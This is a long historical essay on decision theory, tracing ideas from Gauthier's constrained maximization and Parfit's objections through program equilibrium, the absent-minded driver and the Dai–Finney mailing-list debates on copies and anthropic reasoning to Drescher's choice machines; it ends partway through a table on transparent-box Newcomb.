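The philosopher David Gauthier thought it was rational to pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he defended *constrained maximization*, which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs, and otherwise maximizing your own utility. The constrained maximizer chooses a disposition, because people who can see your disposition will make agreements with you that they wouldn't make with a cheat. Gauthier allowed that it would be even better to seem trustworthy and cheat in secret, but he thought most of us are too "translucent" to manage it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes the view as saying that we should try to benefit ourselves through our dispositions, and that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it benefits us to have.

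Parfit's counterexample takes place on a desert island. You threaten to blow people up until they become your slaves, and my only defense is to turn myself, visibly, into someone who ignores threats. One day, in a lapse, you threaten to blow us both to pieces unless I hand over a coconut. Is it rational for me to refuse? The answer depends on which version of the view Gauthier holds:

- If an act is rational whenever I had good reason to acquire the disposition behind it, I should refuse and die. Gauthier at one time accepted this.
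- If I must also still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made my life go better, I may hand over the coconut. But suppose that ignoring threats once saved my life. Then the disposition has been good for me overall, and I should again refuse and die.
- If the disposition must be benefiting me *now*, I may always hand over the coconut. Unfortunately for Gauthier, I may then break my promises too, because trustworthiness benefits me while I am making an agreement and seldom when my turn comes to keep it.

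The third version would also let the hitchhiker keep his money, since being trustworthy helps him in the desert but costs him $1,000 once he is home. Gauthier needed a principle that binds the hitchhiker but not the man with the coconut, and Parfit's cases show how hard it is to state one.

Parfit also reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had started from the ordinary self-interest theory and argued that it implies we should believe his own theory instead. The two theories are incompatible, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, it hardly matters what it implies we should believe. Gauthier then dropped that starting point and argued directly that we do better by accepting his view. Parfit answered that this gives us a practical reason to hold the belief, as a bribe would, but no evidence that the belief is true.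 I think his answer is decisive against the inference from "useful to believe" to "true". It has less force against someone like Greene, who holds that a theory of rational choice *is* a theory of what reliably gets people what they value, given their beliefs.

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier proposed a different test. According to MacIntosh (2022), he held that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. Paying for the ride passes this test, because a hitchhiker who pays is better off than one who never meant to. Drinking the toxin also passes, because the drinker is ill for a day but becomes a millionaire. Under the same test, someone whose threat has failed to deter should not carry it out. Updateless decision theory is stricter, because its agent follows the plan that looked best in advance even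 when, after bad luck, following it brings only a loss.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) made the plan the object of choice. A *resolute* chooser works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later does so because of that resolution, even where a fresh calculation would favor something else. The difference from Gauthier is easiest to see in a general formula that Greene extracts from Gauthier's work: if at some time t₀ it maximizes expected utility to follow a plan that includes doing A at a later time t₁, then one should do A at t₁. The result depends on t₀. The hitchhiker's best plan includes paying if the plans are evaluated before the driver has looked at his face, but not if they are evaluated afterwards.

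McClennen put t₀ at the moment when the agent actually makes a resolution. This is clear, but it doesn't cover the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which you first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. You had no chance to make a resolution beforehand, so resolute choice lets you take both boxes, and you will probably leave with $1,000. Greene found that McClennen had noticed a way out in a footnote, where he left open whether an agent might be guided by what they *would have* resolved if they had thought about the matter earlier. McClennen took the idea no further, but following that hypothetical resolution is close to the rule that Dai later made central.

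### Programs that read each other

Whether a person really has a disposition is hard to establish. With a computer program you can read the text. J. V. Howard, in "Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (1988), considered programs that play the game after each has received the other's code as input. One such program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. (Writing it takes a trick, since the program has to contain a description of itself, but logicians had long known how to do this.)

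Moshe Tennenholtz turned the idea into a general theory in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Each player submits a program that determines their act, and a pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. With Hofstadter's payoffs, if both players submit the comparing program, each gets $3. If one player switches to any other program, the comparing program defects and that player gets at most $1. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though D still dominates C in the underlying game. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support a wide range of outcomes in one-shot games, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent.

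All of this is consistent with causal decision theory. I choose my program before yours runs, and yours reads mine, so my choice *causes* your program to cooperate. Superrational players' choices have no such causal link, which is why economists could accept program equilibrium and still reject superrationality. The comparing program is also very fragile. If two programmers have the same idea but one types an extra space, their programs will defect against each other. Between 2010 and 2012, contributors to LessWrong looked for programs that cooperate based on a proof about the other program's behavior, however that program's code is written.

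### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein found a conflict between plan and act that involves no predictor and no second player. Their 1997 paper "On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall" describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads somewhere disastrous (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and if he misses both, he spends the night in a motel (1). The two exits look the same, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

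He can't plan to "exit at the second", because he will never know which junction he is at. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

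Now he arrives at a junction. Under his plan he always reaches the first one and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. If he is at the first, a driver who continues with probability p can expect 4p − 3p², as before. At the second, he can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Averaging the two gives

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

Sticking to p = 2/3 scores 1.6, but the formula gives its highest score, 1.8, at p = 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn when he was in the bar. But if he makes this change at every junction, his trip is worth only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. Repeatedly revising the 3/5 to match his new habits and recalculating does not solve the problem, because it brings him to p = 4/9 and a trip worth about 1.19.

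The calculation is wrong because it counts his behavior at the second junction twice, once when he imagines being there and once when he imagines being at the first with the second still ahead. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied to this effect in 1997, arguing that a driver at a junction controls only the turn in front of him and should treat what he does at the other junction as given. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, then continuing now is worth (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1) = 1.6, and exiting now is worth (3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4) = 1.6. The two values are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With these payoffs, 2/3 is the only probability for which this is true.

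That removes the contradiction, but the reasoning at the junction then contributes little. An indifferent driver has no reason to exit rather than continue, or to randomize at exactly 2/3, a number that still comes from the calculation he made in the bar. Dai discussed Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper in a LessWrong post in September 2009 and argued for choosing the plan directly.

### The parallel line in philosophy journals

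Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher and early causal decision theorist, tried to justify one-boxing without giving up the causal theory. In the usual causal diagram of a decision, the act has effects but no causes. In "Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations" (2003), Spohn added the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the act. In Newcomb's problem, this situation also causes the prediction. An agent who evaluates the situation together with the resulting act can therefore count the million among the situation's effects and take one box. Spohn used the same method to justify drinking the toxin and cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and returned to the argument in "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion: Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box" (2012).

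Timeless decision theory has a similar diagram, with an abstract computation where Spohn puts a state of the agent. A causal decision theorist will object to Spohn that the state the predictor examined is in the past, so nobody can now choose it. An abstract computation has no date, so this objection doesn't apply directly to Yudkowsky's theory, though other objections do.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne kept to choosing single acts in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004). In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She enjoys every piece, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave Eden, which she would hate. Eating any one piece doesn't affect whether she eats infinitely many of the others, so it can only add to her pleasure. The same holds for every piece, so she eats them all. If she could bind herself to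 a plan in advance, she would choose to eat a large finite number. They concluded that rational people are punished in such cases "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self-bind".

Greene thinks this diagnosis proves too much. A traveller who could charm any driver into giving him a lift would also get home, yet nobody says that the hitchhiker's problem is a lack of charm. Some agents can't bind themselves, and a theory of choice still has to cover what they should do.

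Christopher Meacham made a similar argument in "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010), and also set out, without explicitly endorsing it, a theory for agents who have no means of binding themselves. He called it *cohesive decision theory*. Its agent chooses a *comprehensive strategy* (CS), a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem the agent could face, and picks the one with the highest value of

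CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w).

Here u(w) is the utility of a possible world w, and ic stands for the agent's *initial* credences, the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence. The colon is deliberately neutral between a causal reading, which gives a relative of CDT, and an evidential one, which gives a relative of EDT. Either way, the agent judges whole strategies by its initial credences, whatever it later observes, and then does what the best strategy assigns to the problem at hand. This is the academic proposal closest to the 2010 version of updateless decision theory, which also compares complete policies by prior probabilities.

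Greene objected that Meacham moved the agent to an earlier state of information, when the hitchhiker needs an earlier time. Suppose the driver decides on 1 July 2013. An agent stripped of all evidence doesn't know today's date. If it is before 1 July, adopting a strategy of paying will help to get him rescued; if it is later, the strategy will only cost him the reward. If the reward is $1,000 and rescue is worth $1,000,000, then under Meacham's theory he should pay only if the initial probability of an earlier date is above 0.001. Whether he should pay therefore depends on where the driver's decision falls in the range of dates the agent might occupy. To avoid this, Greene proposed judging plans from the beginning of the agent's life. His objection is strongest against the causal reading of the colon. On the evidential reading, following a strategy of paying is good evidence that the driver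 stopped, whatever the date.

Timelines Wiki reproduces a passage on the precursors of Dai's theory from a paper written in 2013 or later. The passage cites Gauthier's 1994 article as the precedent for choosing by global policy, credits Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne with applying the idea to an infinite problem, and describes Meacham's procedure as similar to Dai's. Dai posted his first version in August 2009, so Meacham's paper looks like a parallel discovery rather than a source.

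## What did Wei Dai and Hal Finney work out on mailing lists between 1997 and 2006?

Wei Dai came to the idea of choosing a whole policy by asking a different question, which was what people should believe, and how they should bet, in a world that contains copies of them. He worked on this in public for about ten years, mostly on two mailing lists, and Hal Finney was his most persistent correspondent.

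Both men were active in cryptography. In 1998 Dai proposed b-money, a design for electronic money that the bitcoin white paper later cited, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Finney compared b-money with bitcoin in an early discussion of bitcoin. Both also wrote to the Extropians list, whose members discussed mind uploading, life extension and other technologies that might change what people are. In January 1998, Dai invited the list's readers to join a new list about the idea that all possible universes exist (*ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*). His suggested topics included how to assign probabilities to the universe one is in, and whether someone who has not yet observed anything should expect there to be infinitely many observers.

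### Copies and coin tosses

Dai had raised the subject on the Extropians list in September 1997. He asked how often you should expect to see heads if a machine duplicates you every time a fair coin lands heads and leaves you alone when it lands tails.

In *Re: copying related probability question*, Finney (1997) imagined 64 people, one for each possible sequence of six tosses. The person who gets six heads becomes 64 people, the person who gets six tails remains one, and the group grows to 729. On average they remember four heads out of six, so to them heads seems to have a probability of 2/3.

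Finney then doubted that anyone should bet that way. If you put the probability of heads at 2/3, you would be willing to risk $200 to win $100 on one toss landing heads. But one person loses the $200 if it lands tails, while two people must share the $100 if it lands heads. A 1/3 chance of losing $200 and a 2/3 chance of gaining $50 gives an average loss of about $33. At even stakes of $100, the gains and losses balance. Finney concluded that you should decide as if the chance of heads were 1/2, even though two-thirds of your experiences will be of heads.

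Under Dai's own betting test, if you give heads a probability of a, you should accept a bet that costs you 1/a dollars on heads and pays you 1/(1 − a) dollars on tails. Yudkowsky answered 1/3 to one of Dai's questions in the same thread. At that value, the bet costs $3 on heads and pays $1.50 on tails, which looks fair to someone who believes 1/3 but loses 75 cents on average with a fair coin. Two days after his first reply, Finney answered that when cloning is involved, one could instead count gains and losses per copy.

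An unsigned message to the everything-list, *Re: predictions* (1999), separated these ways of counting. You pay $15 if a coin lands tails and receive $10 if it lands heads, and the machine duplicates you on heads. If payment comes after the duplication, each copy gets $10, and the bet is worth (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 15), a gain of about $1.67. If payment comes before, the copies have to split the $10, and the bet loses about $1.67. If the reward is instead a kiss that you value at $10, the timing doesn't matter, because both copies remember it either way. The message used a probability of 2/3 for heads in every case and changed only the payoffs.

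This puzzle closely resembles one that philosophers call Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Adam Elga argued in 2000 for 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the probability should stay at 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing that bears on the coin.

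### Sampling observers and weighing programs

*Anthropic reasoning* is reasoning about evidence that depends on which observer you are or how many observers exist. One of its principles is to treat yourself as someone picked at random from everybody who ever exists to observe anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA).

The self-sampling assumption leads to the *doomsday argument*. Suppose you know you are among the first 100 billion humans, and you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion will ever live. Your chance of being this early is 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/2,000 under the second, so self-sampling makes the smaller total 1,000 times more probable than the larger. The argument also depends on who counts as an observer, which is called the *reference class* problem. In *Re: practical reasoning and strong SSA*, Dai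 (1999) and another list member discussed a variant of the assumption that samples *observer-moments*, brief stretches of an observer's experience, instead of whole observers.

Dai had by then suggested a way to avoid choosing a reference class. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* tentatively identifies a message of 21 January 1999 as his first statement of the view later known as UDASSA (universal distribution, absolute self-selection assumption). In UDASSA, an observer-moment is a piece of information, and its weight depends on the length of the shortest computer program that picks it out. If that program is L bits long, the weight is 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter gives 1,024 times the weight. One can think of the program as having two parts, a set of laws that generates a universe and directions for finding the observer-moment inside it. An observer in a universe with simple laws,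 at a place that is easy to specify, therefore has a high weight.

This gives usable odds even when infinitely many universes exist, since the weights have a finite sum. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a different language could reverse the order of two observer-moments whose programs are nearly the same length. List members also argued over whether running a mind a second time, or on a bigger computer, gives its experiences more weight. Dai himself abandoned the view and posted two messages against it in September 2007.

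### Deciding for every instance at once

In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (February 2001) proposed leaving the question of probability unanswered. He described an oracle built to promote some goal, such as social welfare, by answering people's questions. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every significant instance of itself considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen across all the worlds if all of those instances gave that answer, then gives the answer with the best result.

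Dai thought people could decide in the same way. Suppose you have to bet on a coin that has already landed. There are worlds where it landed heads and worlds where it landed tails, and both contain instances of you that can't tell which kind of world they are in. You can decide by considering what follows if they all accept the bet and what follows if they all refuse, without asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

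Sleeping Beauty is a good test of Dai's rule. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $15 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she gains $15 in the heads world and loses $20 in the tails world, where she bets twice. Giving the two worlds equal weight, she loses $2.50 on average, so she should refuse. If the researchers honor only Monday's bet, always accepting gains her $15 or loses her $10, so she should accept. A Beauty who assigns heads a probability of 1/3 and values each bet separately gets the first case right and the second wrong, and one who assigns it 1/2 does the reverse. Dai's rule gets both right without assigning a probability to heads after she wakes.

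The physicist Jacques Mallah replied that Dai had reintroduced probability. The oracle still needs to know how much weight, or *measure*, each kind of world has, and the ratio of these weights functions as a probability. Mallah granted that deciding is different from finding something out, and that someone's goals can take account of observers outside the reference class. Dai answered that an agent may care about any feature of the whole collection of worlds. He added that anthropic reasoning "can't exist apart from a decision theory", because beliefs that never affect an action could be anything.

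Mallah's point about measure is correct, but the oracle can fix its weights in advance and needn't revise them when it learns which question it faces. UDT later kept this feature. It is harder to say how freely an agent can choose the weights, and Finney took up that question in December 2001 in *relevance of the real measure*. A man could care only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs, and bet accordingly. Finney granted that this is rational in a sense, but thought it would go badly in practice, because what the man is likely to experience still depends on measure.

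### The argument of June 2002

In April 2002 Dai asked the everything-list who shared his interest in decision theory as it applies to a world made up of all possible universes (*decision theory papers*, Dai, 2002). He recommended two papers, including one by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know.

A dispute about copies began in June. Finney had asked whether one *should* value running the same pleasant experience twice. Dai (2002), in *Re: When Programs Benefit*, replied that this is like asking whether one should value classical music, since people either do or don't. He soon noticed that the self-sampling assumption does not allow for such a preference, and he built a case to show this in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002).

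In this case you become four copies, A1, A2, B1 and B2, on separate computers. A1 and A2 see the millionth binary digit of pi, while B1 and B2 see the opposite digit. None of them knows which copy it is, and each must guess the true digit. A copy that guesses wrong is ended at once. If they guess right, A1, B1 and B2 each get a very pleasant experience, and A2 gets a slightly less pleasant one. If your strategy is to guess the digit you see, A1 and A2 are right and you get one experience of each kind. If your strategy is to guess the opposite digit, B1 and B2 are right and you get the better experience twice.

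Suppose the experiences are worth 10 and 8. By self-sampling you have a 1/4 chance of being each copy, so guessing the digit you see is worth (10 + 8)/4 = 4.5 and guessing the opposite is worth (10 + 10)/4 = 5. The second strategy is worth more whatever the values are, as long as one experience is better than the other. But someone might prefer one of each experience to two of the better one. Dai proposed that you consider yourself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and ask which pair of results you would rather bring about, much as the oracle did.

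The next day Dai added that the argument didn't need experiences at all. The copies could be winning prizes for the original, who likes a television more than a stereo but would rather have one of each than two televisions. On 18 June Finney objected that the values of separate experiences must simply be added together. A twentieth apple is worth less than the first because by then you are sick of apples, but if 20 versions of you live in 20 universes and apples are your favorite fruit, each should have an apple. This objection doesn't apply to the version with prizes, since the prizes all go to one person. Dai still withdrew his claim on 27 June, saying in a postscript that he had probably been using the assumption incorrectly.

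### Two copies and a prison sentence

On 15 July, Dai (2002) explained in *SSA and game theory* that he had forgotten that the copies are several decision makers whose choices interact, which makes the problem one for game theory. In his simplified case, two copies of a subject, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A chooses 1, the subject wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the subject wins a stereo, and otherwise a good television. Of the three prizes, the subject ranks the good television first and the stereo last, but most wants a good television and a stereo together.

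Naive self-sampling favors option 2, because a television of some kind always beats a stereo. Dai's new analysis asks what you should do if you expect the other copy to choose 1. Choosing 1 as well gives the subject the good television and the stereo. Choosing 2 gives either the worse television and a stereo or two good televisions, depending on which copy you are, and both are less welcome. So both choosing 1 is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. (Dai's message twice names option 2 as the rational choice here, evidently by a slip, since his own inequalities favor option 1.)

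Considering yourself to be both copies also leads to option 1. Dai rejected that method because of a second game, which he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. The players have separate interests, but each has forgotten whether he is A or B. The sentences are as follows:

| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 year | 10 years |
| Defect | 3 months | 5 years |

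If you consider yourself to be both players, you compare one year each with five years each and cooperate, which Dai said "contradicts our intuition". Under his game-theoretic method, if you expect the other player to cooperate, you get three months by defecting and a year by cooperating, whichever player you turn out to be, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Dai gave up the earlier method because it recommends cooperating, and he offered no separate argument that cooperating is a mistake.

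Finney was well placed to question this because he had been reading James Joyce's book on causal decision theory, which Dai had recommended. In *Re: being inside a universe*, posted on 12 July, Finney (2002) wrote that he had always taken one box, though he thought Joyce made a pretty good case for two. He also applied the book to a puzzle of Bostrom's. Adam wants a deer to come by, so he resolves to have children with Eve, and thereby found the human race, only if no deer appears. If none appeared, Adam would be the first of billions of people, which self-sampling treats as very improbable, so the deer is likely to come. Finney saw that this is a Newcomb problem, because Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer is coming but does not cause it to come.

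In *Re: SSA and game theory*, posted on 16 July, Finney (2002) asked why amnesia should matter when the two players' payoffs are the same. He connected the game to the dispute between evidential and causal theorists and to Hofstadter's superrationality. He also asked whether someone whose copies will play the game should firmly decide to cooperate before being copied.

Dai agreed that amnesia shouldn't matter, and took this as a further reason not to think of yourself as both players. He accepted that the commitment would be rational if you could make it before the copying. But he thought the dispute between causal and evidential theory concerned single agents and was irrelevant to a two-player game. He added that he was beginning to doubt causal decision theory for other reasons.

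### One program, run twice

Finney sent his main reply on 17 July. He supposed that A, B and the original are all deterministic programs. Any random numbers they need come from an internal generator that produces a fixed sequence from its starting state, and the duplication copies that state too. A and B then carry out the same calculation, step for step, and both know it.

Finney couldn't see how the idea of a Nash equilibrium applies to such players. To test an equilibrium, you have to imagine changing your choice while the other player keeps theirs, which is physically impossible here because the other player must choose as you do. The table of prison sentences shows four outcomes, but only two can happen. Either both players serve one year or both serve five, so they should cooperate.

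This is Hofstadter's argument without its weakest assumption, that his friends would reason alike. Finney's players know they run the same code. A causal decision theorist can still reply that your choice doesn't *cause* your copy's choice, but must then evaluate an outcome in which one program gives two different answers to the same input.

Finney then turned to Newcomb's problem. He made a remark about time machines that echoed Nozick's on backward causation, then considered an experimenter without a time machine. The subject is again a deterministic program. The experimenter runs it until it chooses, resets it to its starting state, fills the boxes based on that choice, and runs it again. The second run makes the same choice as the first, so the prediction is never wrong.

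The subject knows that it will be in this situation twice and can't tell which run it is in. In the first run, its choice causes the experimenter to fill the second box or leave it empty. So the subject can estimate a 50% chance that its choice causally affects the contents, and Finney thought this might justify taking one box "even from a causal analysis".

The numbers bear him out. Use the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, and suppose that in either run the subject cares about the money it finally collects. If this is the first run, taking one box instead of two puts $1,000,000 in the second box, which the later run will collect whatever it does about the $1,000. If this is the second run, the contents are already fixed and taking one box costs $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is

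(1/2 × $1,000,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,500.

Taking one box would still be better if the chance of being in the first run were far smaller. If that chance is s, taking one box is better whenever s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which is true when s is above 1/1,001 (just under 0.1%). The calculation holds the other run's choice fixed, as causal decision theory requires, so it doesn't assume that the two runs agree.

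However, the argument works only if the predictor creates a simulation of you that could wonder which run it is in. An experimenter who forecasts your choice from a questionnaire or a brain scan may never do so. The simulated subject must also care about money that will be spent only in the later run, which is natural if it regards both runs as itself and less so if it expects to vanish when the experimenter rewinds. The argument doesn't justify cooperation between the two prisoners, either. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, so a causal theorist who is unsure which copy he is will still defect. Finney's case for cooperating therefore depends entirely on his first argument, which is based on counting outcomes.

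Dai later recalled that he had written back to agree with Finney, and that neither of them had taken the matter further. Yet the decision theory he posted on 11 August 2002, less than four weeks later, went the other way. It tests one candidate strategy at a time, for all the observer-moments you might be. For each alternative act it adds up

P(s) × P(m) × P(c) × u

over every description s of the whole collection of universes, every observer-moment m you might be if s is true, and every hypothesis c about what causes what. Here u is the utility of the result if *that one observer-moment* switches to the alternative while all the others stay with the strategy. The strategy passes if no switch does better.

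In the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails this test because if only you switch to defecting, your sentence falls from a year to three months. Defection passes because if only you switch to cooperating, your sentence rises from five years to ten. The calculation would be the same for Finney's two identical programs, although neither can switch alone.

### The decision maker as a piece of mathematics

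Dai returned to the subject on 29 March 2006. In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006), he asked whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, and suggested approaching the question through decisions. He listed five steps that an ideal decision maker would take:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to "me", meaning my present observer-moment.
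2. Identify the mathematical structures that contain me as a part.
3. Decide which of those I care about.
4. For each option, deduce what my taking it would entail in each structure I care about.
5. Take the option whose consequences I prefer overall.

Dai admitted that these steps might be impossible for humans, but he proposed them as the ideal for an AI. The agent doesn't need to find out which of the structures physically exist. It might decide to care only about the physical ones, but Dai doubted that it could identify them and saw no reason why it had to ignore the rest.

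This procedure no longer uses equilibrium or the probability of being one observer rather than another. The agent again chooses for every place where it occurs, as the oracle did in 2001. But "me" still means a single observer-moment, with its particular memories and perceptions. The procedure selects an act for that moment and doesn't compare complete policies.

Brent Meeker, another list member, objected that Dai's agent seems both to be a mathematical structure and to stand outside it, making choices. Dai took the worry to be that a structure which knew what it was could deduce its own decision and skip the five steps. He answered that it could not, because if there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the prediction. The method would be wrong about that AI, so Dai concluded that an agent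 can learn its decision only by making it.

This argument proves a little less than Dai claimed. It shows that no method of self-prediction works for every agent that could use it, but an agent that never defies its predictions might still predict itself correctly. The argument also doesn't rule out prediction by outsiders, such as Finney's experimenter, who can predict the subject perfectly by running it to the end, provided he doesn't tell it the result.

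The argument answers Meeker's objection and explains how a deterministic program can have options. If the program already knew that it would take one box, supposing that it took both would contradict what it knew, and it couldn't sensibly ask what would follow. Dai had made a similar point in August 2002, when he cited Lipman and wrote that no decision would be possible if the agent knew every logical truth. The agent has to be uncertain about a fact that already follows from its own code, a condition that later writers called *logical uncertainty*.

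Bruno Marchal, a regular contributor to the list, disputed the steps themselves. He held that nobody can identify the structure that corresponds to their own experience, except by a lucky guess, and that infinitely many structures would contain it. Dai's third step doesn't remove that difficulty, because choosing which structures to care about requires some way of picking them out.

### What Dai remembered

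Dai later recalled in comments on LessWrong that he came to decision theory because he was trying to solve anthropic reasoning and none of his attempts satisfied him. He then saw that a decision theory without updating could avoid the problem. His messages support this account. The copying puzzle dates from 1997 and the proposal to stop asking for the probability of heads from 2001, eight years before his *Towards a New Decision Theory* set out the first version of UDT.

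He also recalled that his early theory was far more complicated than the later one. He had noticed that it would cooperate with its twin in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so he added complications to make it defect, without questioning the accepted view that defecting is rational. The messages of 2002 closely match this account. In July, Dai dropped the rule of considering yourself to be both players, giving as his reason that it leads to cooperation. The theory he posted in August included an equilibrium test that produces defection.

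Dai later gave Finney less credit than the archive supports. In one recollection, he wrote that Finney was the only person who seriously tried to understand his idea, but that Finney couldn't or didn't appreciate it. That describes June 2002 fairly well, when Finney was arguing that the values of separate experiences must add up. But in July, Finney defended the view of the copies as one decision maker, two days after Dai had rejected it. Dai acknowledged this in another comment, after coming across the message of 17 July again. He said that it came close to some of the ideas behind timeless decision theory, and that it had probably influenced him even though he had forgotten it.

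Dai said that Yudkowsky changed his mind about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofstadter's argument hadn't convinced him, because it isn't clear that humans reason similarly enough, but he was persuaded by Yudkowsky's fallback argument that Hofstadter's conclusion holds at least for AIs that know each other's source code. Finney had already made the argument in a 2002 message, for programs that each knew the other was running the same code.

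## What did Gary Drescher add in 2006?

In March 2006, Dai argued that a deterministic program can have options because it learns its decision only by making it. Gary Drescher reached a similar view of choice by another route in *Good and Real* (2006), which MIT Press published about five weeks later, on 5 May according to Timelines Wiki. Drescher had earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1989 and written an earlier book on artificial intelligence. According to his publisher's biography, he was an independent scholar and had recently been a visiting fellow at Tufts University's Center for Cognitive Studies, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett directed.

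Much of the book is about physics and consciousness. According to Tom Clark's review, also titled *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher defends an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the universe branches but evolves deterministically, and a view of time in which past, present and future all exist equally. In the last third of the book, Drescher addresses the worry that choosing is pointless if the future already exists.

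### Machines that choose

Drescher begins his answer by distinguishing two kinds of machine. A *situation-action machine* follows rules such as "in situation X, do A" without representing why they are good rules, like a person who looks up what to do on a list in their wallet. A *choice machine* works out what would happen if it took each available action, then picks one according to how much it values the results. Drescher drew this distinction before his 2006 book, since Dennett credited him with it in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason interview about Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003).

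In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Drescher (2009) illustrated this with a virtual world whose program determines everything that happens in it. A creature in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left, so it moves right. The creature was never going to move left, but it didn't move left because it reasoned about what would happen if it did.

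Drescher argued that the creature really chose, even though its program had already settled the outcome. A program that adds a list of numbers also settles the result in advance, and the addition still takes place. A creature that gave up choosing because the outcome was already settled would get less fruit, so anyone who wanted to build an agent that achieves its goals would build a choice machine.

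Dennett and many other philosophers already agreed that choice and determinism are compatible. Drescher's more unusual claim was about the rule every choice machine needs for working out what would happen if it took a given action. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which rule to use. Drescher mentioned accounts by David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but doubted that either was necessarily the right one for making choices.

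### Acting for what you cannot cause

In the talk, Drescher defined a property, P, of the universe's state a billion years ago. That state has P if and only if the laws of physics, applied to it, lead to his right hand being up now. If he would like, on a whim, for the ancient state to have had P, he only needs to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past, and it doesn't cause the past either, because causes come before their effects. But in a deterministic universe he can't raise his hand and find that P was false. Drescher concluded that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. If he left his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would be making the fatalist's mistake.

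Drescher called the connection between the hand and P a *subjunctive* means-end relation, after the grammatical mood of "if I were to". In this sense, an act is a means to a goal when the goal would hold if you did the act. Usually this is because the act causes the goal, but the relation can also hold without causation.

One reader of the talk's transcript accused Drescher of a logical slip. The reader argued that the hand must go up given the laws and the earlier state, but that this doesn't make the hand's movement unalterable in itself, since it depends on what the agent decides. The reader thought the main argument survived, and it does, because Drescher only needs the hand and P to match.

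Hardly anyone cares about P, but in Newcomb's problem a million dollars depends on something like it. Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings a few minutes beforehand and runs a simulation from it. If you take one box, the snapshot must have captured a state that leads to that choice, and the predictor will have filled the second box. So you should take one box.

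Two-boxers reply that the problem punishes rational people, just as an exam could give marks only for wrong answers. Drescher found this comparison suspect, because the person taking the exam doesn't know about the strange marking, whereas you know how the predictor works and can allow for it. This won't persuade a two-boxer, who also knows how the predictor works but thinks it is too late to do anything about it. Drescher has to answer that objection with the example of the raised hand.

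### A million in plain sight

Drescher pointed out that the predictor's job is easier in the ordinary version of the problem, where you can't see into the second box. If you could see the contents, you would learn the result of the simulation before choosing, so the simulation would have to include its own result. In his version, both boxes are transparent, and he avoided this regress by having the predictor simulate you seeing a million dollars in the larger box, whether or not the money will really be there. The predictor puts a million dollars in the real box if the simulated you takes only the larger box, and leaves it empty if the simulated you takes both.

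With a perfect predictor, there are four possible policies, and these are their results:

| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | What you find | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the larger box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
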